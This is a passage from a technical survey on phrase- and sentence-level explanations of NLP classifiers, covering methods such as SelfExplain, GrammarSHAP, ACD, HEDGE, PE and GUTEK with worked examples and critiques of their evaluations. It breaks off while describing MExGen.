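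A classifier can also use phrases as its input features. *A Computational Framework for Multi-Modal Social Action Identification* (Anastasopoulos and Williams, 2017) divided tweets about protests into words and multiword expressions and trained a naive Bayes classifier on their counts. Keeping "tear gas" as one unit preserves its meaning as a crowd-control weapon, which is lost when the words are counted separately. Naive Bayes adds up one term per expression, so an explanation can report those terms exactly. Neural classifiers lack this additive form, so an explanation in phrases has to estimate what each phrase contributed.

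Noun phrases give a shorter list of units. *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2022) uses them to explain which topic a classifier assigned to scientific papers and news articles. The researchers adapted a method that scores every phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree, but found that scoring them all took too much computation for long documents. They compared the highlighted phrases with key phrases marked by people, using F1, which combines the share of highlighted phrases that were correct with the share of marked phrases that were found. Averaged over exact and partial matches, their method scored 0.389 on one set of scientific abstracts, against 0.367 for the best alternative. It led by smaller margins on two other scientific datasets and trailed on news, 0.276 to 0.286. These results measure plausibility, since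 people chose the key phrases without regard to the classifier.

Noun phrases capture topics better than opinions. The noun phrases in "The film is not bad, but the ending is unwatchable" are "The film" and "the ending", which leave out every word that expresses a judgement.

### Constituents from a parser

A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases, called constituents. In the film review, the constituents include the two clauses, and within them "The film", "is not bad", "the ending" and "is unwatchable". Parsers follow the conventions of the hand-analysed sentences they were trained on. In the Penn Treebank, the usual source of such sentences for English, "not" attaches to the verb phrase in a sentence like this, so "is not bad" is a constituent but "not bad" isn't.

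Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, built constituents into the classifier. Their method adds layers to RoBERTa or XLNet, two language models comparable in size to BERT, and trains everything together, so it explains the resulting model and not an existing one. The network computes a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each word and a vector $\mathbf{u}_S$ for the whole sentence. For each constituent $j$, the method then works as follows:

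1. Average the vectors of the words in the constituent to get $\mathbf{u}_j$.
2. Subtract the sentence vector from the phrase vector, after setting negative entries in both to zero: $\mathbf{t}_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_j) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_S)$.
3. Feed $\mathbf{t}_j$ to a small classification layer, which returns a probability $s_j$ for the label that the model predicted.
4. Subtract this from the probability $p$ based on the whole sentence, giving the relevance $r_j = p - s_j$.

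Rajagopal and colleagues interpret $s_j$ as the prediction without the phrase, so they take a large $r_j$ to mean that the phrase is important. This interpretation is open to doubt because the method never removes the phrase from the text and reruns the network, and the vectors of the phrase's words already contain information from the rest of the sentence. Training also rewards the small layer for predicting the correct label from the $\mathbf{t}_j$ vectors, which conflicts with treating them as the text without the phrase. A second added layer retrieves similar phrases from the training data, such as "great food" for a review that mentions good soup.

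Across five datasets, the extra layers lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and raised it by up to 1.4 when the second layer retrieved five phrases. To test sufficiency, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier only on extracts from film reviews. With each review's top two phrases, at most a fifth of the text, it reached an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for extracts chosen by attention weights and 0.90 for full reviews. The retrieved training phrases gave 0.93, more than the full reviews, which shows the limits of this test. It measures how well an extract predicts the label, whether or not the first classifier used that extract.

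In the main test with people, 14 computer science students judged explanations of 50 film-review sentences. SelfExplain's output scored 32 per cent higher for adequate justification and 29 per cent higher for understandability than highlighted words and influential training examples. The competing explanations differed in method as well as in units, so the gains can't be credited to phrases alone. In a smaller test of simulatability, three judges predicted the classifier's output for 16 texts, balanced between those it had classified correctly and incorrectly, and did 22 per cent better on average with the explanation.

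Constituents are easy to read but not always informative. For one review that the model labelled positive, the top phrases were "corny", "schmaltzy" and "of heart" (from "kind of heart warming").

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) computes Shapley values for constituents, using an existing classifier. A parser first produces the tree, and the program lists the groups of words at each level, from single words up to complete sentences. After matching the parser's words to BERT's subword tokens, the program runs Kernel SHAP at each level with the groups as units, so every altered text keeps or replaces a whole constituent. The film review has ten units at the word level and three at the clause level, because a parser keeps "but" apart from both clauses, so the number of possible texts falls from 1,024 to eight. The program calculates each level separately, so a phrase's value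 need not equal the sum of its words' values, just as a word's value need not equal the sum of its pieces' values.

Mosca and colleagues replaced missing words with BERT's mask token instead of words from other texts, and report that this made the program 60 times faster. They explained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 20 film reviews and measured the average time per explanation on a laptop. GrammarSHAP took 183 seconds. Computing word values with standard Kernel SHAP and adding them up along the tree took 3,554 seconds, but that version used replacement words, so the difference doesn't show how much time is saved by using phrases. A third method, which groups words in pairs without a parser, took 2 seconds, but Mosca and colleagues found its groups too coarse to show opposing sentiments within a sentence. They judged quality by inspecting examples and ran no human test. Delaunay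 found that placeholders disrupt some newer models, so the masks would probably need checking before use outside the BERT family.

### Growing phrases from words

Contextual decomposition computes phrase scores from the network's internal calculations. Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced it in 2018 for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended it to other networks and used it to build phrases automatically.

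The method takes a phrase and splits the output of every layer into two parts, $\beta$ for the phrase and $\gamma$ for everything else, such that $\beta + \gamma$ always equals the layer's real output. At the last layer, $\beta$ is the phrase's score. A layer that multiplies its input by weights $W$ can process the two parts separately, and its constant term is divided in proportion to their sizes. The difficulty comes with functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. There the rule is

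$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If the phrase contributes +3 to a unit and the rest of the text contributes −4, the total is −1 and the unit outputs 0. The rule records this as +3 from the phrase and −3 from the rest. It credits the phrase in full, even though the context cancelled its effect, and assigns the whole interaction to the context. This is a convention, much like the equal split in Shapley values.

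One decomposition costs about as much as running the classifier once. To avoid presenting every possible phrase, Singh and colleagues added a clustering procedure and named the combination agglomerative contextual decomposition, or ACD. For text, it runs from the bottom up:

1. Compute a contextual decomposition score for every word and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take from the queue all groups that score close to the highest, and add them to the hierarchy.
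3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word on either side to form candidate phrases.
4. Give each candidate a priority equal to its own score minus the score of the group it came from, and put it in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the hierarchy includes every word.

Singh and colleagues call the priority in step 4 an interaction score, but it also includes the new word's separate effect. With the scores from the opening example, extending "bad" to "not bad" gives 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2, which is the sum of the interaction (1.4) and the score of "not" alone (−0.2). A strongly positive word can therefore join a phrase early without interacting with it.

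A hierarchy can add to a list of words by showing how a network combines phrases. In one example, an LSTM wrongly labelled a negative review as positive. ACD gave the correct signs to two long phrases, "a great ensemble cast" and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The score turned positive only when the phrases were joined, so the mistake lay in how the network combined them.

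Eleven graduate students, all with a course in machine learning, took two tests. In one, they had to pick the more accurate of two classifiers from explanations of two predictions, one that only the first classifier got right and one that only the second did. The weaker classifier was a copy of the stronger with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which cut its accuracy on film reviews from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent. On the reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and with plain contextual decomposition. ACD's lead was statistically significant over integrated gradients and over deleting words, but not over plain contextual decomposition, so this test is better evidence for the phrase scores than for the clustering. In the other test, students ranked four kinds of explanation by how much trust they inspired, and ACD ranked significantly higher than the other three on the reviews.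 Trust is a weaker measure, since an explanation can inspire it without helping anyone judge the classifier.

### Splitting a text at its weakest interactions

*HEDGE* works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and keeps cutting it until only words remain. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, designed it to need only the classifier's output, whereas contextual decomposition requires a separate rule for each type of layer. For a text of $n$ words:

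1. Begin with one span that contains the entire text.
2. For every possible cut within every current span, calculate the interaction between the part to the left of the cut and the part to the right.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $n-1$ cuts have been made.

Because the interaction between two parts may depend on what surrounds them, HEDGE averages over the presence and absence of neighbouring spans. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two parts, $N$ the set containing them and their neighbours, and $M$ the number of spans in that set. With $f$ the probability of the predicted label, the interaction is

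$$\phi(a,b) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{a,b\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{a,b\}) - f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S \cup \{b\}) + f(S)\big]$$

The bracketed expression is the calculation that gave 1.4 for "not bad", repeated for each combination $S$ of neighbours. HEDGE replaces absent words with the padding token normally used to fill up short texts.

HEDGE scores a finished span by running the classifier on that span alone and subtracting the highest probability of any other label from that of the predicted label. With two labels and a probability of $p$ for the predicted label, the score is $2p - 1$. The scores in the opening example could have come from probabilities of 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.7 for "not bad". In probabilities, the interaction is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. This is half of 1.4 because probabilities range from 0 to 1, while the scores range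 from −1 to 1.

Suppose the text is "honestly not bad" and "honestly" has no effect on the score. On the first scale, there are two possible cuts:

| Cut | Interaction |
|---|---|
| honestly / not bad | 0.4 − 0 − 0.4 + 0 = 0 |
| honestly not / bad | 0.4 − (−0.2) − (−0.8) + 0 = 1.4 |

HEDGE makes the first cut, so the hierarchy shows "not bad" at +0.4 before dividing it into −0.2 and −0.8.

Chen, Zheng and Ji describe this as finding the weakest interaction, but their formula selects the lowest value, which may be a strong negative interaction. Suppose a review that the classifier labels positive contains "not good", with scores of −0.2 for "not", +0.8 for "good" and −0.6 for the pair. The interaction is −0.6 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −1.2. The formula would separate "not" from "good" before making a cut where the interaction is zero. Comparing absolute values would keep the pair together.

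They also tried merging the most strongly interacting neighbours from the bottom up, but this worked less well. When every word is a separate unit, interaction estimates have larger errors, and early mistakes carry over into later merges. For an LSTM classifying "a waste of good performance", merging connected "waste" with "good" only at the last step, while splitting found "waste of good" midway and scored it as the most important phrase.

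The evaluation used an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT on two sets of film reviews. The faithfulness tests removed the top 20 per cent of words and measured the drop in the predicted label's probability, as comprehensiveness does. For BERT on short reviews, HEDGE scored 0.479 and the next best method, deleting one word at a time, scored 0.464. On long reviews, HEDGE scored 0.411 and the next best method, sampled Shapley values, scored 0.355. These figures are little evidence about phrases, because the test took its words from the bottom of the hierarchy, after HEDGE had split the text into single words.

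Chen, Zheng and Ji devised a cohesion score to test whether the words in a span work as a phrase. They scattered the words of the top-scoring span at random through the rest of the text and measured how far the probability fell, averaged over 100 attempts. For the LSTM, HEDGE's spans scored 0.020 on short reviews and 0.050 on long ones, against 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD's. These small leads could partly reflect longer spans, because scattering a longer span disturbs more of the text and the score doesn't adjust for length. For BERT, HEDGE's spans scored 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones. Chen, Zheng and Ji conclude that BERT depends more on context than the two older networks.

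In the human test, nine crowd workers saw 100 long reviews, each with the top feature from each method. They guessed whether the classifier had predicted positive or negative, or said they could not tell. Features from HEDGE and ACD could be very long, so the researchers limited them to five words. The scores below are the shares of guesses that matched the LSTM's prediction.

| Method | Unit shown | Matching guesses |
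|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | word or phrase | 0.89 |
| LIME | word | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out | word | 0.82 |
| Sampled Shapley values | word | 0.78 |
| L-Shapley | word | 0.75 |
| C-Shapley | word | 0.73 |
| ACD | word or phrase | 0.68 |
| Kernel SHAP | word | 0.56 |

The best and the second-worst results both came from methods that can show phrases, so the larger units did not help by themselves. HEDGE beat LIME, which shows single words, by four reviews in a hundred. Workers could read the whole review, and the LSTM was right about 87 per cent of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged the review correctly would have scored close to 0.87. With HEDGE, the share of matching guesses fell to 0.84 for the convolutional network and 0.75 for BERT, although BERT was the most accurate of the three classifiers.

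### Spans from a graph of token interactions

Some classifiers read two texts together, for example to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The relevant phrases then come in pairs, one from each text. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) describes finding such pairs with Louvain community detection, an algorithm that divides a network into densely connected groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the following version:

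1. Find the attention head in the final layer that matters most for the predicted answer. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that computes how much each token's vector draws on every other token's.
2. For each pair of tokens from different texts, combine the attention weights in the two directions into a single number.
3. Build a graph in which the tokens are points and these numbers are the weights of the lines between them.
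4. Divide the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm.
5. Within each community, join neighbouring tokens from the same text into spans and pair them with spans from the other text.
6. Score each pair of spans by the average weight of the token pairs it contains.

The Louvain algorithm looks for a division with high modularity, which measures how much more weight falls inside the communities than would be expected if the lines were placed at random:

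$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the total weight of all the lines, $L_c$ is the weight of the lines inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum, over the points in $c$, of the weights of the lines attached to each point. The algorithm starts with each token in its own community and moves tokens into neighbouring communities as long as $Q$ rises. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process.

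Suppose one text contains "man" and "fast asleep" and the other contains "man" and "wide awake". The weights are 0.8 for asleep–awake, 0.3 each for asleep–wide and fast–awake, 0.2 for fast–wide, 0.6 for man–man and 0.1 for man–awake. Putting everything in one community gives a modularity of 0. Separating the two instances of "man" from the other four words gives

$$Q = \frac{1.6}{2.3} - \left(\frac{3.3}{4.6}\right)^2 + \frac{0.6}{2.3} - \left(\frac{1.3}{4.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.36$$

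The method then pairs "fast asleep" with "wide awake" and gives them a weight of 0.4, the average across their four word pairs. The word pair "asleep" and "awake" has a weight of 0.8 on its own, so averaging favours short spans over the complete phrases that the method is meant to find.

The graph has no lines between words of the same text, so however strongly the classifier combined "not" and "bad", they would end up in one span only if both were connected to similar words in the other text. Attention weights also differ from the interactions in HEDGE. They describe how information moves in one layer, while HEDGE's interactions measure how the output changes when a word is missing. Attention weights take less computation, because running the classifier once produces all of them. The later section on testing covers whether the resulting span pairs reflect the classifier's behavior better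 than tokens or token pairs.

### Faster hierarchies

HEDGE needs much more computation as texts get longer. It considers $n(n-1)/2$ candidate cuts for a text of $n$ words, and with one neighbour on each side, each candidate requires up to 16 altered texts. That comes to at most 3,040 altered texts for a 20-word sentence and 318,400 for a 200-word review. A program can reuse many of the scores, but Chen, Zheng and Ji still limited their tests on long reviews to 2,000 examples because of the computation required.

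Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, aimed to speed up the process and to allow phrases whose words are not adjacent. They consider "Even" and "sorrow" an important pair in the sentence "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness". Neither HEDGE nor ACD could select that pair without the words in between.

PE first places the words in a hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can represent trees compactly because distances grow quickly towards the edge. One projection, trained on the class labels, places words close together if they indicate the same class. Another, trained on parsed sentences, places words according to their depth in the grammatical tree. PE then gives each pair of words a score that falls with the pair's effect on the prediction and rises with the distance between the words and with their depth in the tree. It joins the lowest-scoring pairs first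 and continues until it has built a complete hierarchy.

Much of the saving comes from replacing Shapley values with the drop in score when part of the full text is removed. In the "not bad" example, removing "not" lowers the score by 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2, and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. These drops add up to 1.8, although the phrase scores only 0.4, because each drop includes the whole interaction of 1.4. Chen, Li and colleagues justify the shortcut partly by noting that the attention mechanism does not depend on word order. But the orderings in the Shapley formula determine which words are already present when another is added, not the order of words in the sentence.

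On three datasets with BERT, PE built hierarchies twice as fast as one earlier method for scoring phrases and six times as fast as a hierarchical method that relies on LIME. It also did better when the top 20 per cent of words were deleted. Its lead over a hierarchical method based on leaving out one word at a time was 0.235 on short film reviews and 0.067 on longer business reviews. This deletion test, like HEDGE's main test, ranks single words, and it favours scores based on removing words. Chen, Zheng and Ji had suspected this bias when the leave-one-out method did well in their experiments. When Chen, Li and colleagues dropped parts of PE one at a time, the removal score mattered more than either of the geometric terms. The speed claim is well supported, but the faithfulness results provide little evidence about whether PE groups the right words.

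### Readable phrases against interacting phrases

HEDGE ranked "waste of good" as the most important phrase in "a waste of good performance". A parser would never produce this phrase, because it would group "good" with "performance". In another review, BERT correctly treated "not a bad" as positive, whereas an LSTM missed the negation and relied on "bad". A parser would group "a bad" with the noun after it and leave "not" outside. In both cases, the phrase that decided the prediction crosses a grammatical boundary. An explanation built from small constituents would split the interaction between two units, and one built from larger constituents would add words that may not matter.

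Phrases based on the classifier's own interactions can be hard to read, however. The highest-scoring three-token phrases that ACD found in film reviews include "language sexy ." and ": disappointment.", with punctuation counted as tokens. For one review it displayed "classic disney adaptation of" as a phrase. Such fragments can help a developer looking for a fault, since an odd boundary may be a clue, but someone who wants to know why a review received a low rating will probably learn more from a phrase like "is not bad". Readers may also interpret a phrase differently depending on the words around it, as discussed in the section on readers.

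The human tests don't show which kind of phrase is better. SelfExplain's judges compared constituents with highlighted words and training examples. HEDGE's crowd workers compared words with phrases found through interactions, and GrammarSHAP had no human test. The studies also used different readers and different classifiers, all about BERT's size or smaller. HEDGE scored 0.89 and ACD 0.68 on the same reviews and the same LSTM, which suggests that how a method selects and scores its phrases can matter at least as much as whether it follows the classifier's interactions.

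An explanation could combine the two approaches by starting with constituents and checking the boundaries between them. Dividing the film review into "The film", "is not bad", "but", "the ending" and "is unwatchable" gives five units and only 32 possible texts, so it is practical to score them all and calculate every interaction between neighbouring phrases exactly. A large interaction would mean that the parser had separated words that the classifier combines. The explanation could then merge the two phrases or report their interaction separately. Neither SelfExplain nor GrammarSHAP includes such a check.

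## Sentences and longer passages

Sentences are useful as units of explanation only when a text has several of them, as most film reviews, news articles and medical abstracts do. The example review, "The film is not bad, but the ending is unwatchable", is a single sentence. A sentence-level explanation would give it one number, the change in score from removing the entire text, which would not show how the classifier arrived at its label.

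Programs that split text into sentences are fast and mostly accurate, but they can make wrong splits at initials and abbreviations. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) includes an explanation of a classifier's prediction for a review of *Lawrence of Arabia*. The sentence splitter, from the language library NLTK, cut the name "t . e . lawrence" into three, so one unit was just "e ." and another began with "lawrence during world war i". Since a text has few sentences, one wrong split can assign a sizeable share of the credit to the wrong text.

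### Fewer combinations and more natural text

Rychener and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP should alter texts by removing sentences instead of words, partly because there are fewer combinations to sample. Passages in SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia extracts, average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences. Removing words from a passage of average length can therefore produce about $2^{137.7} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{41}$ texts, while removing sentences can produce about $2^{5.1} \approx 34$. A sample of 20 altered texts covers 58 per cent of the sentence combinations and a negligible fraction of the word combinations.

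These totals exaggerate the difference, because a linear surrogate model doesn't need every combination. If the units did not interact, finding every coefficient would take only one more text than there are units, or about 139 texts for the words and six for the sentences. Interactions raise both numbers. Still, 20 texts are far too few for 138 words and probably enough for five sentences, so the argument holds whenever calls to the classifier are slow or expensive.

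The other reason is that removing random words separates verbs from their subjects and produces out-of-distribution text. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" would reverse its answer, and the explanation would describe how the classifier treats ungrammatical text rather than the reviews people write.

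To measure the damage, they took 10,000 of the Wikipedia extracts and made two altered copies of each. One copy lacked a random sentence, and the other lacked the same number of words, chosen at random. They ran all the texts through BERT and recorded the final vector of the start marker as a summary of each text. They then compared the sets of vectors by their Wasserstein distance:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[\lVert x-y \rVert\big]$$

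Here $P$ and $Q$ are two sets of vectors, and $\Pi(P,Q)$ contains every way of matching the points in one with the points in the other. The distance between the sets is the smallest average distance between matched points that any matching gives. The vectors lay 8.6 from the originals after word removal and 4.1 after sentence removal. Rychener and colleagues give no distance between two batches of unaltered text, so it is hard to say whether 4.1 is small.

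In their second experiment, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the vectors of original texts from those of altered ones. This experiment has a clearer reference point than the first because guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy near 0.5 means the alteration left little trace in the vectors. They tested four language models on text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, the *New York Times* and Reddit. The table gives the range of accuracies across these four sources.

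| Language model | Five words removed | One sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79–0.81 | 0.57–0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 0.78–0.79 | 0.56–0.57 |
| ELECTRA | 0.91–0.92 | 0.60–0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86–0.87 | 0.70–0.76 |

Sentence removal was harder to detect even though it took out about five times as much text, with an average sentence in the Wikipedia extracts running to 27 words. RoBERTa is a partial exception, because a missing sentence could still be detected from its vectors much of the time. For classifiers built on it, removing sentences reduces the problem without solving it.

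Neither experiment measured how well a classifier performs on the altered texts. Rychener and colleagues expect normal accuracy after sentence removal, but a summary vector can look ordinary even when the text has lost the sentence that "it" or "however" refers back to. They suggest using words for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for very long texts whose sentences depend heavily on one another.

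### A benchmark with sentences as the right answers

Rychener and colleagues built GUTEK on these arguments. It splits a text into sentences, removes a few of them at a time and, like LIME, fits a linear regression to the classifier's scores. It starts with the texts that lack one sentence, continues with those that lack two, and stops when it reaches its budget, rather than sampling at random. All of these texts are close to the original, so GUTEK omits LIME's similarity weights.

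Staying so close to the original text can miss important sentences when they repeat each other. Suppose a five-sentence review has two sentences that are each enough to make the classifier certain of a negative label, and three that have no effect. Removing any one sentence doesn't change the score, and removing two lowers it only if they are the two that matter. A budget of ten texts covers the five single removals and five of the ten possible pairs. If the pair that matters is not among those five, every sentence gets zero. The Shapley value would give ½ to each of the two sentences that matter.

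Rychener and colleagues tested GUTEK on QUACKIE, a benchmark of their own design in which a classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The underlying data records where the answer is, and the benchmark counts the sentence containing it as the correct explanation. The main measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of sentences found in both the explanation and the correct answer, divided by the number found in either. When each consists of one sentence, the result is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the average is roughly the percentage of passages for which a method picks the right sentence. QUACKIE has two classifiers, called Classif and QA. These are the results on the Wikipedia passages, with token scores summed within each sentence for every method except GUTEK and the random baseline:

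| Method | Altered texts | IoU, Classif | IoU, QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| SHAP | 100 | 54.85 | 65.92 |
| Gradient saliency | none | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Integrated gradients | none | 66.73 | 85.93 |
| Random | none | 24.64 | 25.38 |

With ten altered texts each, GUTEK found the right sentence more than twice as often as LIME. On a random subset of passages, LIME still trailed when it had 1,000 altered texts. But the benchmark's right answer is a sentence, which favors a method that scores sentences directly. With ten texts, LIME had to estimate well over a hundred word scores and then add them up to score each sentence. If the benchmark had marked only the few words that state the answer, GUTEK could not have matched them exactly.

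The gradient results suggest that LIME's main problem was its small budget. Gradient saliency also scores tokens, but it computes the scores from the network's internals without sampling. With the QA classifier, its summed scores did slightly better than GUTEK on Wikipedia, and on Reddit posts they led by 85.26 to 76.86 when GUTEK had ten texts. With Classif, GUTEK was clearly ahead. The benchmark is therefore good evidence for removing whole sentences when a program can query a classifier only a few times, but much weaker evidence that sentence explanations are more faithful in general.

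Rychener and colleagues also argue that sentences provide context. For one negative film review, LIME's top word was "worst", while GUTEK's top sentence described a character as "one of the worst villains i have ever seen in a movie". From the sentence, readers can tell that "worst" referred to the villain and not to the screenplay. However, the classifier was a random forest using TF-IDF, which records how often words occur, weighted by their rarity. If it counted single words, as such classifiers usually do, it could not have detected what "worst" described. The sentence reflects the review accurately, but readers may credit the classifier with an understanding it lacked.

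### Stability across models and across runs

Zafar and colleagues asked whether sentence explanations are more stable than token explanations. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on film reviews (10 sentences on average), medical abstracts (8 sentences) and Wikipedia articles that were either neutral or promotional (117 sentences). For each text, they took the quarter of the units with the highest attributions and compared the set with the one from another model or another run. Their measure was the Jaccard index, which is the same calculation as IoU. If two sets of $k$ units have $s$ units in common, it is

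$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s}$$

They made three comparisons. The first was between two models that differed only in their initial random weights. These models nearly always agreed on the labels for film reviews and Wikipedia articles, so a robust explanation should give high overlap. The second was between a trained model and a copy with random weights in all the layers after the pretrained part. High overlap here would suggest that the explanation does not depend on what the model learned. The third was between ten runs of SHAP on the same model and text, which can differ because SHAP samples combinations at random. The table shows the median overlap for sentences relative to tokens, in percentage points, with the range across the four classifiers. SHAP scored the sentences directly.

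| Texts | Two trained models (higher is better) | Trained and untrained (lower is better) | Repeated runs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 | +62 to +67 |
| Medical abstracts | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 | +25 to +65 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | +12 to +36 |

Sentences did better in eight of twelve cases in the first comparison, ten of twelve in the second and all twelve in the third. In the film reviews with BERT, the two trained models had identical top sentences 53 per cent of the time and never had identical top tokens. The trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common 49 per cent of the time, and no top tokens in common 8 per cent of the time.

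Part of this contrast comes from the measure. Suppose two explanations rank the units of a text at random. If the text has four sentences, the top quarter is one sentence. The two explanations have the same top sentence a quarter of the time, giving an overlap of 1, and otherwise the overlap is 0. If the text has 100 tokens, the top quarter is 25 tokens, and the two sets typically share around six, giving an overlap of about 0.14. The chance of an exact match is one in $\binom{100}{25}$, or about one in $2.4 \times 10^{23}$, and the chance of no overlap is about one in 4,600.

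| Two random rankings | 4 sentences | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identical top quarter | 25% | practically never |
| No overlap | 75% | about 0.02% |
| Median overlap | 0 | about 0.14 |

Coarse units thus push overlap towards 0 or 1. In the comparison with an untrained model, sentences in this example would score about 14 points higher than tokens, although neither ranking contains any information. For film reviews, sentences scored 11 to 17 points higher than tokens with three of the four classifiers. By chance, a ten-sentence review would have no overlap 62 per cent of the time if its top quarter is two sentences and 29 per cent if it is three, so chance could explain the observed 49 per cent.

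The two trained models agree more often than chance would explain. Two random rankings of ten sentences would have identical top quarters at most 2 per cent of the time, far less than the 53 per cent observed. For tokens, a single disagreement among 25 rules out an exact match but lowers the overlap only to 24/26, or 0.92, so the complete absence of exact matches isn't evidence against using tokens. Reporting medians hides low overlaps among the sentence comparisons, because once more than half of them equal 1, the median is 1 however low the others are.

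The Wikipedia articles are a useful check because they have many more sentences. Even if a classifier reads only the first 512 tokens, BERT's usual limit, about 20 sentences remain, so an exact match by chance is very unlikely. On these articles, the two trained models agreed less on sentences than on tokens with all four classifiers. Sentences also had lower overlap in the comparison with the untrained model, which counts in their favour. A simple interpretation is that sentence rankings of long articles varied more between models, whether or not the models had been trained on the task.

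The improvement across repeated runs has a different explanation, which is that a text has far fewer sentences than words. Zafar and colleagues allowed SHAP $2M + 2^{11}$ combinations for a text of $M$ units. For ten sentences, this comes to 2,068, about twice the 1,024 combinations that exist, so repeated runs can differ little. For a review of 232 words, the word-level budget is about 2,500, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The benefit disappeared when Zafar and colleagues computed token scores first and added them up to get sentence scores. These summed scores varied more between runs than the token scores in eight of twelve cases. Showing sentences therefore makes an explanation more stable only if the method also removes whole sentences when it computes the scores. Scores computed directly for sentences can also differ in value from summed token scores, as happens with words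 and their pieces.

With SHAP, summing had little effect on the overall pattern in the first two comparisons. With integrated gradients, where summing is the only option, sentences did better than tokens between most pairs of trained models but worse in ten of twelve cases against the untrained model. One possible cause is that long sentences have more token scores to add, so they can reach extreme totals in either model.

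Further evidence against sentences comes from Zafar and colleagues, who removed the top-ranked units one by one until the predicted label changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove 15 per cent of the text when removing tokens and 61 per cent when removing sentences. They suggest that the decisive words are spread over the whole review, so nearly every sentence has to be removed. The figures are hard to compare, however, because removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words, and removing scattered tokens may change the label simply by making the text unnatural. The section on testing discusses this problem.

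### Sentence highlights and human accuracy

Zafar and colleagues also hired workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing site, to label 50 film reviews or 50 Wikipedia extracts each. One group saw plain text, another saw highlighted words and a third saw highlighted sentences. Workers had to give the correct label rather than predict the classifier's. The researchers considered the two tasks nearly equivalent because BERT was right at least 92 per cent of the time, and they thought correct labels mattered more in practice.

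Both kinds of highlighting covered 10 per cent of each text. They scored each word that was split into subword tokens by averaging the tokens' scores. For sentences, they cut off the highlight at the 10 per cent limit. In a film review of average length, 10 per cent is 23 words, also the average sentence length, so workers must often have seen only part of a sentence highlighted. The times below are in seconds for the whole set of 50.

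| Condition | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, time | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 2,111 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

Highlights of either kind lowered accuracy on the film reviews, and the differences among the three groups were statistically significant (p = 0.001). On the harder Wikipedia task, accuracy was highest with sentence highlights, but the differences among the groups were not significant (p = 0.19). Because they made several comparisons, Zafar and colleagues counted a difference between two groups as significant only if p was below 0.017. The difference between words and sentences did not meet this threshold on either task (p = 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia). Their accuracy tests therefore do not support their conclusion that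 sentences are "significantly" easier for people to use.

Even these p-values are probably too low. The tests treated 2,150 labels of film reviews and 1,950 of Wikipedia extracts as independent observations, but each worker supplied 50 of them, so only 43 and 39 people took part. A worker's carelessness or good judgement affects all 50 of their labels. The largest effect was on time. On the Wikipedia extracts, workers took about 18 minutes longer with highlighted words than with highlighted sentences. The two groups had 12 and 15 people, and times varied widely in both. If the spreads that Zafar and colleagues report are standard deviations across workers, the difference is a little under two standard errors. The result is promising but needs a larger study.

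### Splitting only the passages that matter

A sentence of 27 words can have a high score because of two of them. Coarse-to-fine methods look for those words without paying to score every word in the text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, describe one called MExGen. It works as follows:

1. Divide the text into large units, such as paragraphs or sentences.
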